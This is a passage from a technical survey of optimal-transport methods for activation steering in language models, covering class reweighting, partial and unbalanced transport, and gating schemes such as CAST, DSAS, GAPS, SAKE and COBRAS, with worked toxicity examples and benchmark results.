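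Experiments with digits support the same conclusion. Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the source images from half of the classes. Accuracy was 75.7% without adaptation and 83.2% with DANN. Weighting the alignment part of DANN's objective by the true class ratios raised accuracy to 94.4%, while weighting only the classification part raised it to 84.5%. With the original, more balanced data, weighting the alignment raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Unweighted DANN still beat the baseline, so it helped less than it could have but did not cause negative transfer.

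The theorem guarantees that aligning the reweighted distributions is enough if the feature space divides into regions that each contain a single class, the same one in both domains, and if every class has a positive share of the target. The interval example violates the first condition after the shifts, because each half of the interval contains both labels. A related error bound divides by the smallest target share, so it becomes useless as that share approaches zero. Guo and colleagues object that such definitions therefore do not apply to partial domain adaptation. They derive a different bound that weights each class's mismatch by its target share, so a class missing from the target adds nothing to that term.

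Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the necessary weights without target labels, using a classifier's mistakes. Suppose 20% of the source comments are threats, and a classifier flags 90% of the threats and 10% of everything else. If it flags 10% of the comments in a target without threats, all of them are false alarms, and the estimated weight for threats is correctly 0. In general, the method solves Cw = μ for the weights w, where C records the share of source comments with each combination of true class and classifier answer, and μ records the share of target comments that get each answer. It requires C to be invertible and the classifier to make the same kinds of mistakes in both domains.

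Suppose the target contains many discussions of murder cases, and the classifier flags 15% of it. The calculation counts the extra flags as threats, estimates their target share at (0.15 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) ≈ 6%, and gives them a weight of 0.31. If threats keep 6.25% of the reweighted source in the line example, and complaints and questions split the rest 60 to 40, DiM drops from +1 to about +0.48. Guo and colleagues likewise argue that, with weighting in general, outliers with small weights still do harm. They instead draw a new training set that matches the target's estimated class shares, so their method also depends on the estimate.

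Estimating whether an example belongs to a shared class gets harder as the number of extra classes grows. *Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation* measured the error rate of weights used for this on Office-Home, varying the share of all classes that only the source has.

| Classes found only in the source | Highest error rate at which weighted alignment beats source-only training | Error rate of estimated weights |
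|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 35% | About 30% |
| 75% | 20% | Above 50% |

In the second case, even alignment designed to leave out the extra classes does worse than no alignment. According to the study, this happens because training on so many source classes squeezes the target features into fewer dimensions, which makes shared and private classes harder to separate.

Reweighting also doesn't settle how an edit should treat a threat at inference time. In the line example, the corrected DiM would move threats from 10 to 11. Threats no longer distort the edit for other comments, but there is no reason to move the threats themselves.

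### Frozen layers and a stronger baseline

In the usual domain adaptation setup that Wilson and Cook describe, a feature extractor makes the two domains look alike and feeds a task classifier, and training adjusts both. Steering edits the activations but leaves the weights of the model's later layers unchanged.

The lower bound still applies despite this difference because it holds for every classifier, including one fixed in advance. Freezing the later layers may even concentrate the error on the edited text. If those layers classify the attribute perfectly on unedited civil text, then εₜ = 0, and in the 20% example the error on the edited source text must be at least 0.2. The rise and fall in accuracy applies less directly here because it happened during training. The strength setting α is a poor substitute for training time because it only moves states along a fixed path.

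The benchmark results are even weaker evidence. A source-only classifier has never learned from the target domain, so alignment can help it. A language model has normally trained on both toxic and civil text and can read warnings in either. The unedited model is therefore a strong baseline for any attribute that the edit should preserve, and alignment can improve little there. By Wang and colleagues' reasoning, this makes negative transfer more likely. Gains like those on VisDA can come only from the behavior that the edit is meant to change. *IDEEA* argues that shifting attention heads (parallel units within a layer) that carry no information about this behavior does not change it, but adds noise and makes the model less useful.

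Steering also harms different data from partial domain adaptation: it changes the meaning of the source text, whereas the errors of interest in partial domain adaptation are on target examples that end up near a source class that the target lacks.

### Missing labels

Steering datasets label the behavior but seldom label attributes such as warnings. The bounds hold without attribute labels, but calculating the bounds, choosing class weights and measuring the gap for each group all require them.

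This is easier to fix in steering than in unsupervised domain adaptation, which assumes that target labels are unavailable. A steering researcher has both sets of texts and can have people label a sample of each, then estimate class shares by counting the labels, without the confusion calculation. Labels are also the only way to notice cross-label matching, because the two distributions of hidden states look perfectly aligned when it happens. Tanwani used a few labeled target examples to align each class separately, and a robot's recognition of real objects improved from 26.8% to 91.0%. The method had other new parts, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

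### Averages, tokens and stacked edits

An edit fitted to text averages acts on single tokens. For an affine edit T(x) = Ax + b, the average of the edited tokens equals the edited average. DiM and the full-covariance map have this form, so results about the distribution of text averages still hold if the edit acts on every token. Linear-AcT is also affine, except when it skips values outside the range of the fitting data, as it does for removal tasks. Single tokens vary more than averages, so many of their values will probably lie outside that range. CHaRS doesn't preserve averages in this way because its routing weights depend on the state.

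However, later layers use the separate token states rather than text averages, and combine them through attention. Even an edit that matched the distribution of single tokens exactly could leave their combinations unmatched. For example, if two words are equally common in both sets but appear together only in toxic comments, the token distributions match but the comments remain easy to tell apart. The lower bound then isn't useful for an attribute that depends on the combination, such as a threat made of ordinary words. It still applies to attributes that a classifier detects from one token at a time.

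The unavoidable errors from edits at several layers don't add up if the first edit matches source states to target states exactly for whole texts. Later layers apply the same computation to both, so the states stay matched and edits fitted afterward would change nothing. Real edits match only approximately. Each later edit can bring the attribute's share closer to the target's but can also add errors of its own, so the total damage has no simple formula.

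Edits can also overshoot if they are fitted separately, rather than one layer after another as in AcT. If the fitted shift is +1 at each of two layers and the first shift carries over unchanged to the second layer, applying both moves the second layer's states by +2, the same as a single edit at α = 2.

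## Partial and unbalanced transport: leaving some mass unmatched

Class weights keep threats from distorting an edit, but using them requires knowing or estimating how common threats are in each set. Partial and unbalanced transport need no class labels. They don't require all source mass to move, and the transport cost determines which mass stays behind.

### Two ways to relax the sums

In partial transport, the row and column sums become upper limits. Source group i may send at most its share pᵢ, target group j may receive at most its share qⱼ, and the user fixes the total mass m that has to move (m is a mass in this section, not the source mean):

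minimize Σ πᵢⱼcᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ πᵢⱼ ≤ pᵢ, Σᵢ πᵢⱼ ≤ qⱼ and Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ = m.

Setting m = 1 gives full matching. *Partial Distribution Alignment via Adaptive Optimal Transport* describes an equivalent form without a fixed m. This form subtracts a constant κ from every cost and lets the plan move any amount of mass within the limits. Matching an isolated pair lowers the total only if its cost is below κ, so κ acts as a cutoff, and raising it raises m.

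Unbalanced transport replaces the limits with prices. Write aᵢ for the mass that leaves source group i and bⱼ for the mass that reaches target group j. The plan minimizes

Σ πᵢⱼcᵢⱼ + λ KL(a‖p) + λ KL(b‖q), with KL(a‖p) = Σᵢ (aᵢ ln(aᵢ/pᵢ) − aᵢ + pᵢ).

Each KL term is zero when the sums equal the shares and grows when they are too small or too large. As λ increases, the plan approaches full matching.

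To see what λ does, take one source group and one target group, both of mass p, that are too far from everything else to exchange mass with any other group. If a share s of the mass moves at cost c, the objective is

psc + 2λp(s ln s − s + 1).

The factor 2 is there because the same mass is missing on both sides. Setting the derivative p(c + 2λ ln s) to zero gives

s = exp(−c/(2λ)).

With λ = 5, a pair at squared distance 1 keeps 90% of its mass and a pair at squared distance 25 keeps 8%. At λ = 50 the shares are 99% and 78%, and at λ = 0.5 they are 37% and almost nothing. The share falls gradually with distance, so no λ keeps all of one pair's mass and none of the other's.

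Fatras notes that replacing KL with total variation, which applies a fixed penalty per unit of missing mass, gives partial transport. The objective for the isolated pair is then psc + 2λp(1 − s), which is linear in s, so all of the mass moves if c is below 2λ and none moves if c is above 2λ.

### The line example with the threats left out

In the earlier example, complaints with swearing (A) are at 0 with a share of 0.5, insulting questions (B) are at 4 with 0.3, and threats (U) are at 10 with 0.2. The target is half civil complaints (A′) at 1 and half civil questions (B′) at 5. Partial transport gives these plans:

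| Mass to move, m | Moved from A and B | Moved from U | Cost | Average displacement of the moved mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 of 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | +1 |
| 0.8 | All | 0 | 0.8 | +1 |
| 0.9 | All | 0.1 | 3.3 | +0.33 |
| 1 | All | 0.2 | 5.8 | −0.2 |

At m = 0.8 the plan drops the threats and moves A and B by +1 each, which is correct. At m = 0.9 it also has to move half of the threats, and sending them to B′ changes the edit. At m = 0.7 it drops the threats plus a tenth of the total mass from groups that do have counterparts. This mass could come from A or B, since both move the same distance, so a slightly low m wastes some data here but doesn't change the edit.

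Partial transport also helps where full matching damaged a matched group. With target shares of 0.6 and 0.4, full matching sent a third of B to A′ because the threats took up space that B needed at B′. With m = 0.8, A and B both move by +1. Even at m = 0.9, all of B still goes to B′, which has room for B and half of the threats.

The right m can be smaller than the share of the source that has counterparts. If the target shares are 0.4 and 0.6, A′ can receive only 0.4 of the total mass from complaints, so the correct pairs hold 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. At m = 0.8, the remaining 0.1 must come from complaints or threats sent to B′, both of which have a transport cost of 25. The most mass that can move correctly is Σₖ min(sₖ, tₖ), the same sum as in the counting argument.

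Unbalanced transport with λ = 5 comes close to the right answer for equal target shares. A sends 90% of its mass, B sends 117% and U sends 1%. B sends more than its own mass because B′ is larger than B and the objective also penalizes underfilling B′. The threats send much less than the 8% from the formula because B already fills most of B′.

### The averaging identity after relaxation

Under full matching, the displacements always average to DiM. The proof used the full row and column sums, so a relaxed plan escapes it. Define each group's displacement Dᵢ from the mass that actually leaves, and let m be the total mass moved. The same steps then give

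(1/m) Σᵢ aᵢDᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ bⱼtⱼ − (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ.

The average displacement is now the reweighted target mean minus the reweighted source mean. At m = 0.8, the source mean without threats is 1.5 and the mean of the matched target mass is 2.5, so the average displacement is +1 instead of −0.2. Unbalanced transport with λ = 5 gives +0.99.

Eyring and colleagues prove that an unbalanced plan is an optimal full matching between the reweighted source and the reweighted target. Relaxation therefore changes the share of each behavior in the two sets, and every result about full matching applies to the new shares. If the reweighted sets still contain different proportions of warnings, the matching has to erase or insert some.

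The result also suggests that a researcher could fit a relaxed plan only to obtain the weights, then compute a single steering vector from the reweighted means.

### A dropped group still moves

Excluding threats from the fit, or giving them zero weight, doesn't stop the edit from moving them when the model runs. The fitted shift of +1 still moves a threat from 10 to 11. Similarly, Eyring and colleagues train their maps on reweighted data but evaluate them on all the data, so the network also translates the inputs that the plan discarded.

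In a clustered edit, the averaging formula can divide by a group's original share of the mass or by the mass it sends. The two are equal under full matching but not under the unbalanced plan with λ = 5. Dividing by the original share gives the threats a destination of 0.05, near the origin, and a displacement of −9.95. Dividing by the mass sent gives a displacement of −5, the same as under full matching, even though 99% of their mass was supposed to stay.

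A better choice is to multiply the displacement by the share that left, capped at 1:

min(1, aᵢ/pᵢ) · Dᵢ.

For threats this is about −0.05. Partial transport also limits the damage from blurred routing. With full matching, a complaint that put weight w on the threats' cluster moved by 1 − 6w. If partial transport drops the threats and their cluster gets a displacement of zero, the complaint moves by 1 − w. At w = 0.2, it moves by +0.8 instead of −0.2.

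The range limit that Rodríguez and colleagues place on Linear-AcT could help as well. Without the threats, the range in the example is 0 to 4, so a threat at 10 does not move. But the limit applies to each coordinate separately, and a threat at 3 would still move. Reliable protection requires a rule that detects such inputs while the model runs.

### When the unmatched group is the cheapest to move

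Relaxed transport drops the mass that would have to move far, which isn't necessarily the mass with no counterpart. Suppose the source is unchanged, but the civil complaints are at 7 and the civil questions at 11, each with half of the target mass. A and B should then both move by +7, at a squared distance of 49. The threats at 10 have no counterpart, but they are only 1 away from the civil questions.

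With m = 0.8, the right answer costs 0.8·49 = 39.2. Partial transport finds a plan that costs 21.6:

- All the threats go to the civil questions, at a cost of 0.2·1 = 0.2.
- Two thirds of the insulting questions go to the civil complaints, at a cost of 0.2·9 = 1.8.
- The other third go to the civil questions, at a cost of 0.1·49 = 4.9.
- Three fifths of the complaints go to the civil complaints, at a cost of 0.3·49 = 14.7.

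The remaining complaints stay where they are. The plan keeps all of the mass it should have dropped, and drops mass that had a counterpart. Full matching does better here because it must preserve the order of the groups on a line. It moves A and B by +7, which is right for both matched groups, and U by +1.

How large may the shift be before this happens? If the right shift is δ, the cheapest way to bring in threats is to drop some of A, move the same amount of B into the space at A′, and put threats in B's place. This changes the cost per unit of mass by

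(4 − δ)² + (6 − δ)² − 2δ² = 52 − 20δ,

which is negative once δ exceeds 2.6. The gaps between neighboring source groups are 4 and 6. So distance stands in for meaning only when the change in behavior moves a state much less than a change of content would.

It's unclear which version real toxicity data resemble. Makarov found cluster centers that were close together, which is a bad sign, but did not compare the gaps between them with the shift between the sets.

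Subtracting each set's mean before computing the costs might help. In both versions of the example, this puts A and B 1.2 short of their counterparts and the threats 4.8 beyond B′, so partial transport with m = 0.8 leaves the threats unmatched and pairs the rest correctly. Centering the sets this way amounts to applying DiM first, and it assumes that all behaviors need about the same shift and that the unmatched mass hasn't moved the source mean too far.

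Fatras demonstrated the failure in experiments. In one, 10% of 1,000 points in a plane were outliers closer to the destination than the clean points. Partial transport with m = 0.9, exactly the clean share, moved the outliers and left some clean points behind, a worse result than ordinary transport gave. In another, a network learned to turn handwritten 1s from MNIST into 1s from photographs of house numbers, but 300 of the 2,000 destination images were MNIST 1s. Partial transport matched all 300 at every setting tried (m = 0.9, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5).

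Fatras's remedy is to train a classifier to tell source samples from target samples, then give no weight to samples it assigns to the wrong side, or increase the penalty for moving them. The classifier needs regularization that stops it from memorizing individual labels. With this regularization, it found practically all of the outliers in these tests. An ordinary classifier found none in a similar test on face images. The method can backfire if the two sets overlap, because it then discards clean samples and gives the remaining outliers more influence.

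For toxicity, such a classifier would mainly catch civil comments mislabeled as toxic. A threat is clearly toxic, so a good classifier would put it on the source side, and the transport plan would still move it.

### Results on digits, cells and faces

Eyring and colleagues compared full and unbalanced matching on the three tasks described earlier. For digits and faces, they computed a matching plan for each small batch of training data, sampled pairs from it and trained a network on those pairs. For cells, they drew reweighted samples and fitted a different type of map to them.

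| Task and measure | Full matching | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 to letter O (FID, lower is better) | 9.2 | 12.5 |
| Digit 1 to letter I (FID) | 18.6 | 13.9 |
| Digit 8 to letter B (FID) | 83.1 | 42.6 |
| Early endocrine cells (correct transitions) | 7% | 69% |
| All endocrine cells | 54% | 57% |
| Cells of the other branch | 67% | 85% |
| Male to female faces (FID) | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Male to female faces, hats only (FID) | 111.5 | 108.5 |

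The 8s and the early endocrine cells, which unequal shares had harmed most, improved the most. The 0s got slightly worse, perhaps because the relaxed plan made less use of the plentiful Os. Faces with hats improved slightly, but FID doesn't measure how many of the men kept their hats.

The cell result is the most convincing of these because biologists know which transitions are possible. It also shows relaxation working when distance is a poor guide, since these early cells resemble cells on the wrong branch. But every group in that experiment had a correct destination, so it tested unequal shares, not missing counterparts.

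The fourth task was to predict how cells respond to 35 drugs. For almost all of the drugs, relaxing the requirement to match the training data exactly brought the predicted cells closer to treated cells that the model had not seen.

### Results on partial domain adaptation

The best test of missing counterparts is partial Office-Home, where the source has 65 classes of household and office objects and the target has only 25 of them. *Optimal Transport Meets Noisy Label Robust Loss and MixUp Regularization* (Fatras, Naganuma and Mitliagkas, 2022) compares two methods that differ only in that DeepJDOT uses full transport and JUMBOT uses unbalanced transport. Both take a small batch from each domain and compute a transport plan whose cost combines the distance between image features with the disagreement between the source label and the predicted target label. They then train the network to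 reduce that cost.

DeepJDOT reaches 60.9% accuracy on the target, half a point below training without alignment. Relaxing the sums, as JUMBOT does, raises accuracy by 14.6 points to 75.5%.

Only part of that gain comes from the missing classes. On the ordinary version of Office-Home, where both domains have all 65 classes, relaxing the matching still raises the score from 63.5% (DeepJDOT) to 70.0% (JUMBOT). One reason is that small batches seldom have the same composition. If half of each domain belongs to one class, that class's shares in two random batches of 64 differ by about 7 percentage points on average, and full matching has to pair the excess with examples of other classes. *Unbalanced W-Flow* (2026) identifies the same problem in image generation, where chance differences between batches disturb the transport plan that a generator learns from. Steering edits are usually fitted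 to the whole sample at once, so this part of the benefit may not carry over to them.

Later methods differ in how they leave out the extra classes. The table gives the target accuracy that Fatras and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues report on partial Office-Home and on VisDA (synthetic to real images).

| Method | Kind of transport | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
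| Source-only | None | 61.4% | 45.3% |
| DeepJDOT | Full | 60.9% | – |
| JUMBOT | Unbalanced | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| m-POT | Partial | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MixUnbOT | Unbalanced, with training that tolerates wrong labels | 78.5% | – |
| SSOT | Full, after reweighting the classes | 78.6% | 91.8% |
| BUOT | Unbalanced, between samples and between classes | 76.6% | 93.3% |

SSOT matches the relaxed methods on Office-Home while using full transport, because it first adjusts the source to the target's estimated class shares. Good class estimates can therefore remove the extra classes, as relaxation does. Zhai and colleagues prefer to estimate class shares because, they argue, the penalties in relaxed transport can become too large when the domains differ greatly.

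Chen and colleagues' method, BUOT, uses both. It computes one plan between samples and another between classes, and each informs the other. Replacing unbalanced transport with full transport in BUOT lowers accuracy on all four benchmarks, by about 4 points on Office-Home. This drop is smaller than the gap between JUMBOT and DeepJDOT, probably because BUOT also reweights the source classes.

BUOT also changes the cost to avoid a failure like the one above. Suppose a classifier gives an extra-class source image a probability of 0.7 for class 3, and gives a target image a probability of 0.8 for class 1. The squared difference is only 0.01, so the pair looks like an excellent match even though the classes differ. In such cases BUOT squares the sum instead, which gives 2.25. Accuracy is higher with this cost than with plain squared distance.

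These networks learn their features during training, so each plan can bring shared classes closer together and make the next plan more accurate. An activation edit lacks this advantage because hidden states in a frozen model stay fixed, so a bad first plan remains bad. The comparison with DeepJDOT is good evidence that full transport causes harm when classes are missing, but the size of the gain is little evidence about steering.

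### Choosing how much to leave behind

The user has to set m or λ, and the experiments offer little guidance on how to do so without labels. Eyring and colleagues ran a small grid search over τ = λ/(λ + ε), where ε is the entropy setting and τ = 1 means full matching. They call this choice the main limitation of their method. In an image generation test, FID was 3.59 with full matching, improved to 3.47 at τ = 0.99 and 3.42 at τ = 0.97, then worsened to 3.79 at τ = 0.95.

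Fatras and colleagues chose their settings on one of the 12 Office-Home tasks and reused them on the other 11. Choosing them presumably required target labels for the first task, which are supposed to be unavailable in this problem. In the experiments with outliers, Fatras and colleagues knew what share of the data was clean because they had set it themselves.

The two settings also behave differently when all the points are far apart. Adding the same amount to every cost doesn't change a partial plan, because the cost of every plan with mass m rises equally, but it does affect an unbalanced plan. If unrelated variation between hidden states adds 99 to both costs in the isolated pairs, they become 100 and 124, and λ = 5 keeps less than 0.01% of the mass in either pair. Fatras and colleagues report a related problem, that a small λ can shrink the whole plan, and earlier work compensated with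 an extra multiplier. In a space with thousands of coordinates, m is probably easier to set than λ.

Without labels, one could increase m gradually and track the transport cost of each additional unit of mass. In the original line example, this cost jumps from 1 to 25 at m = 0.8, where the threats begin. In the version with targets at 7 and 11, it rises from 1 to 9 at m = 0.2, to 49 at 0.5 and to 89 at 0.7. It does not jump at 0.8, and stopping at 0.5 would discard every complaint. A clear jump therefore does not prove that the remaining mass lacks a counterpart.

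*Partial Distribution Alignment via Adaptive Optimal Transport* proposes to let the costs determine the mass. It allows negative costs and moves a pair only if doing so lowers the total. For domain adaptation, the cost of pairing x with z is

α‖x − z‖² − β · (agreement between their class probabilities).

With α = 1 and β = 60, this solves both versions of the example if the classifier is perfect. In the harder version, the correct pairs have a cost of 49 − 60 = −11, so they move, while sending a threat to the civil questions has a cost of +1, so the threats stay where they are. But if the classifier finds even 10% agreement between threats and civil questions, that cost falls to −5 and the threats move too. The method needs no fixed m, but the ratio of β to α now acts as the cutoff, and the method relies on the classifier to judge meaning, which distance doesn't capture.

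Steering researchers can instead estimate Σₖ min(sₖ, tₖ) from labeled samples of both sets and base m on that. If 15% of the source comments have no counterpart, labeling a random 200 source comments would estimate that share with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Even with the right m, the plan can drop the wrong comments, as in the failure case, so it would be sensible to read some of the comments it leaves unmatched.

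### Uses on language models' hidden states

As of early December 2026, no published edit for toxicity, truthfulness or a similar behavior appears to use partial or unbalanced transport. AcT, CHaRS and Makarov's variants all start from full transport, as does the description of steering in *Steering by Influence*.

Researchers have used or considered relaxed transport for related problems. *Model alignment using inter-modal bridges* (2025) describes an unbalanced version of its method for aligning the internal spaces of different models and recommends it for noisy recordings of neural activity. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) discusses unbalanced transport for training a small model to imitate a larger one's hidden states. It notes that unbalanced transport tolerates missing groups, but chooses a form of transport that takes less computation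 and sorts the states along random directions without computing a transport plan.

The closest case is CAROT, which edits a language model's hidden states while the model runs. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*. It is meant to help a model answer questions in other languages as well as it does in English. CAROT pairs each question's tokens with those of an English translation. Some tokens have no partner, such as the particles "wa" and "ga" in the Japanese for "I like dogs", which mark the topic and the subject. Full matching would still have to send their mass to some English word.

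The method works in five steps:

1. Remove from each hidden state the part that reveals which language the text is in, and set it aside.
2. Compute an unbalanced plan between the tokens of the two versions, with a distance that allows for the unequal spread of hidden states in different directions.
3. Discard tokens whose mass spreads over too many partners.
4. Move each remaining token toward the average of its English partners, in proportion to the share of its mass that the plan matched. A token with no matched mass keeps its state.
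5. Add the language-specific part back.

The fourth step is the capped formula from earlier, min(1, aᵢ/pᵢ)·Dᵢ. CAROT can apply it at run time because it computes a new plan for every question, and that plan shows how much of each token has a partner. Yamamoto and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and report accuracy gains of up to 11.2 percentage points. That figure covers the whole method, including access to a translation, so it doesn't measure the benefit of relaxing the sums.

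A behavior edit could hardly copy this design. It would need a civil rewrite of the input in place of the translation. A threat has no such rewrite, and an operator who already had one could give it to the model directly.

Replacing the plan in CHaRS with an unbalanced one would be easier, since a modified Sinkhorn algorithm can compute it. Abdullaev and colleagues suggest that a poorly matched cluster sends out little mass, and this change would make that true. But the change alone might have very little effect, because the default routing weights for toxicity stay close to the clusters' original shares. In the line example with equal target shares, blending by the original shares still gives DiM's −0.2. Scaling each displacement by the share of mass that left would raise this to about +0.74. Even then, the threats would need their own cluster, and they probably wouldn't get one with the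 default four.

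## Deciding which hidden states to leave unedited

Leaving threats out of the fit keeps them from distorting the edit, but the finished edit still moves any threat that comes along. A gate can prevent this. While the model runs, it multiplies the displacement by a number g(x) between 0 and 1, so the model continues with

x + α·g(x)·d(x).

At g = 0 the hidden state stays as it was, and at g = 1 it gets the full edit.

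The right value of g depends on whether the input resembles the source data and whether it has a counterpart in the target. An out-of-scope request to solve an equation doesn't resemble the source data. A threat and a complaint with swearing both occur in the source data, but only the complaint has a counterpart in the target. Most gates for activation steering check only for resemblance to the source, so they give both the threat and the complaint the full edit.

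### Gates on single coordinates

Rodríguez and colleagues use the simplest gate in AcT, editing a coordinate only when its value lies between the smallest and largest source values. A few hundred examples estimate the map poorly in the tails, so extrapolating outside that range is risky.

They tested the limit on Gemma-2-2B with eight ranges, from the middle fifth of the source values to the full range, and also with no limit. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. For Linear-AcT, the full source range reduced toxicity most among the settings that raised perplexity by less than one point. Removing the limit raised perplexity further.

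The limit doesn't exclude threats that belong to the source set, though. In the line example, complaints (A) are at 0, insulting questions (B) at 4 and threats (U) at 10, so the threats set the upper end of the range. Keeping only the middle 40% of source values would exclude the threats, but only because they happen to be extreme in this coordinate.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also uses the target data. For each coordinate, it fits one Gaussian to the source values and another to the target values, and edits a new value only if it is more likely under the source Gaussian. It also rules out in advance any coordinate that doesn't reliably distinguish the two sets. With 700 examples per set, a coordinate can be edited only if a random source value exceeds a random target value more than about 61% or less than about 39% of the time.

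They added these gates to two existing methods that decide, token by token, how strongly to steer. They tested two small models on two tasks, reducing toxicity and removing concepts such as "football". For each method they chose the strength that reduced the unwanted behavior most while keeping perplexity and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, close to their unedited values. Comparing the two Gaussians worked better than a range gate in all eight settings. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.5% of the unedited model's continuations were toxic. DSAS, one of the token-level methods, lowered this to 3.5% on its own, 3.8% with a range gate, 1.3% with the Gaussian comparison, and 0.5% with both new gates.

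However, the comparison only measures whether a value looks more like the source than the target. In the line example, with half of the target at 1 and half at 5, the source Gaussian has mean 3.2 and standard deviation about 3.8, and the target Gaussian has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The estimated probability of coming from the source is 53% for the complaints, 37% for the insulting questions and 98% for the threats. The gate therefore edits the threats and leaves the insulting questions unedited, although the questions have a counterpart in the target and the threats don't. A Gaussian fits three separate points poorly, so the gate may work better on real coordinates. Still, the rule has no provision for leaving a value unedited because it is far from the target.

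### Gates on the whole hidden state

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a gate called CAST that switches an edit on or off for a whole text:

1. Collect prompts that should trigger the edit and prompts that shouldn't, and average each prompt's hidden states over its tokens.
2. Center the averages and take the direction in which they vary most. This is the condition vector.
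3. Search for the layer and threshold that best separate the two groups of prompts.
4. While the model runs, measure how closely the hidden state aligns with the condition vector. If the result is on the triggering side of the threshold, apply the edit from then on.

In Qwen 1.5 Chat, a gated edit that makes the model refuse requests raised refusals of harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7%, but refusals of harmless ones only from 0% to 2.2%.

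A threshold puts every input on one side or the other, even an input unlike either group of training prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST's accuracy on two math benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, fell to 0% for every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the problems landed on the harmful side of the threshold, and the model refused them. So this kind of gate can fail to recognize even inputs that have nothing to do with the source.

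*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of the edit continuously instead of switching it on or off. It trains a logistic classifier at each layer to distinguish the source set from a control set of text that the edit should leave alone. It then sets g to the classifier's estimated probability that a token belongs to the source. DSAS trains the classifier on sentence averages, because nobody has labeled which tokens make a sentence toxic, but applies it to single tokens.

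The DSAS tests used 32 sentences in each set. Adding the gate to DiM lowered the share of toxic continuations from 13.7% to 8.6% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 4.5% to 3.5% on Gemma 2 2B, and from 14.2% to 9.8% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Each figure comes from the strongest reduction within a fixed limit on perplexity and MMLU losses. Because the gate weakens the edit on harmless text, the edit can be stronger elsewhere without exceeding that limit.

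Training the DSAS gate doesn't use the target set unless that set is also the control set. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues recommend using it as the control set when the target is broad, as non-toxic text is. Either way, a threat in the source set is labeled "source", so a well-trained classifier gives it a high g. A poorly trained one gives values near 0.5, so the edit applies only about half the displacement. If the full displacement would move a threat from 10 to 5, where the civil questions are, half of it leaves the threat at 7.5, where neither set has any data.

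*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) updates facts in a language model by fitting a full-covariance map from source hidden states, which lead to an outdated answer, to states that lead to the new one. It applies the map only if a new prompt's representation lies within a distance ε of the center of the source states. In tests on 150 edits, a larger ε carried the new fact over to more paraphrases but also changed the answers to more unrelated prompts.

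Checking only for resemblance to the source is reasonable in SAKE because every source prompt should have a counterpart. SAKE gets its target data by running the same prompts again with added instructions that make the model give the new answer. In toxicity data, source examples aren't guaranteed to have counterparts. A distance limit could still exclude some unmatched groups by luck. In the line example, the center is 3.2, the threats are 6.8 away and the complaints are 3.2 away, so a limit of 5 excludes only the threats. If the threats were at 4.5, they would be 2.4 from the new center and the complaints 2.1, so the limit would have to fall between 2.1 and 2.4 to exclude only the threats.

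### COBRAS and its nearest-neighbor variant

COBRAS measures nearness to both sets. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, scale every hidden state to length one, so that the distance between two states is an angle. They then fit what amounts to an entropic transport plan between N undesired examples sⱼ and a set of desired examples tᵢ. The plan has the form

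πⱼᵢ = φⱼ ψᵢ exp(−d(sⱼ, tᵢ)²/(2ε)),

up to a constant, where Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the positive weights φⱼ and ψᵢ. The gate reuses these weights:

1. For a new prompt x, compute one sum over each set, with a bandwidth b:
 S₋(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ exp(−d(x, sⱼ)²/(2b)) and S₊(x) = Σᵢ ψᵢ exp(−d(x, tᵢ)²/(2b)).
2. Multiply the sums and take the negative logarithm, u(x) = −ln(S₋(x)·S₊(x)). A high u means that the data offer little support for an edit.
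3. Find r(x), the share of a set of reference prompts that have a lower u.
4. Set g(x) = min(1, (1 − r(x))/(1 − p)), where p is the cutoff.

At p = 0.7, the best-supported 70% of prompts get the full edit. A prompt at the 85th percentile, counting from the best supported, gets half of it, and one with less support than every reference prompt gets none. COBRAS computes g once, at the last token of the prompt, and uses that value for the whole answer.

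A simpler version works with other steering methods too. It uses only ρ, the distance from the prompt to its 32nd nearest undesired example:

g = 1/(1 + (ρ/R)²⁰⁰).

R is the 98th percentile of the same distance among the undesired examples. The exponent makes g almost a step function, falling from 0.88 at a distance 1% below R to 0.12 at a distance 1% above it.

Dalili and colleagues fitted four methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored them by the share of answers that were both true and informative. They used GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU to test whether LLaMA-3.1-8B kept its other abilities.

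| Method | TruthfulQA score, without / with nearest-neighbor gate | GSM8K, without / with | MMLU, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiM | 61.0% / 58.6% | 15.8% / 48.9% | 59.8% / 61.6% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% / 58.2% | 20.4% / 49.5% | 60.4% / 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% / 61.7% | 1.0% / 47.3% | 45.5% / 61.6% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% / 63.6% | 1.3% / 47.7% | 48.5% / 61.6% |
| Unedited model | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |

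The gate lowered the truthfulness score by 1.8 to 4.5 points and restored nearly all the performance lost to the ungated edits. In a separate test, removing only COBRAS's own two-sided gate raised the TruthfulQA score from 63.6% to 67.6%, but lowered GSM8K from 49.5% to 0.6% and MMLU from 61.6% to 44.4%.

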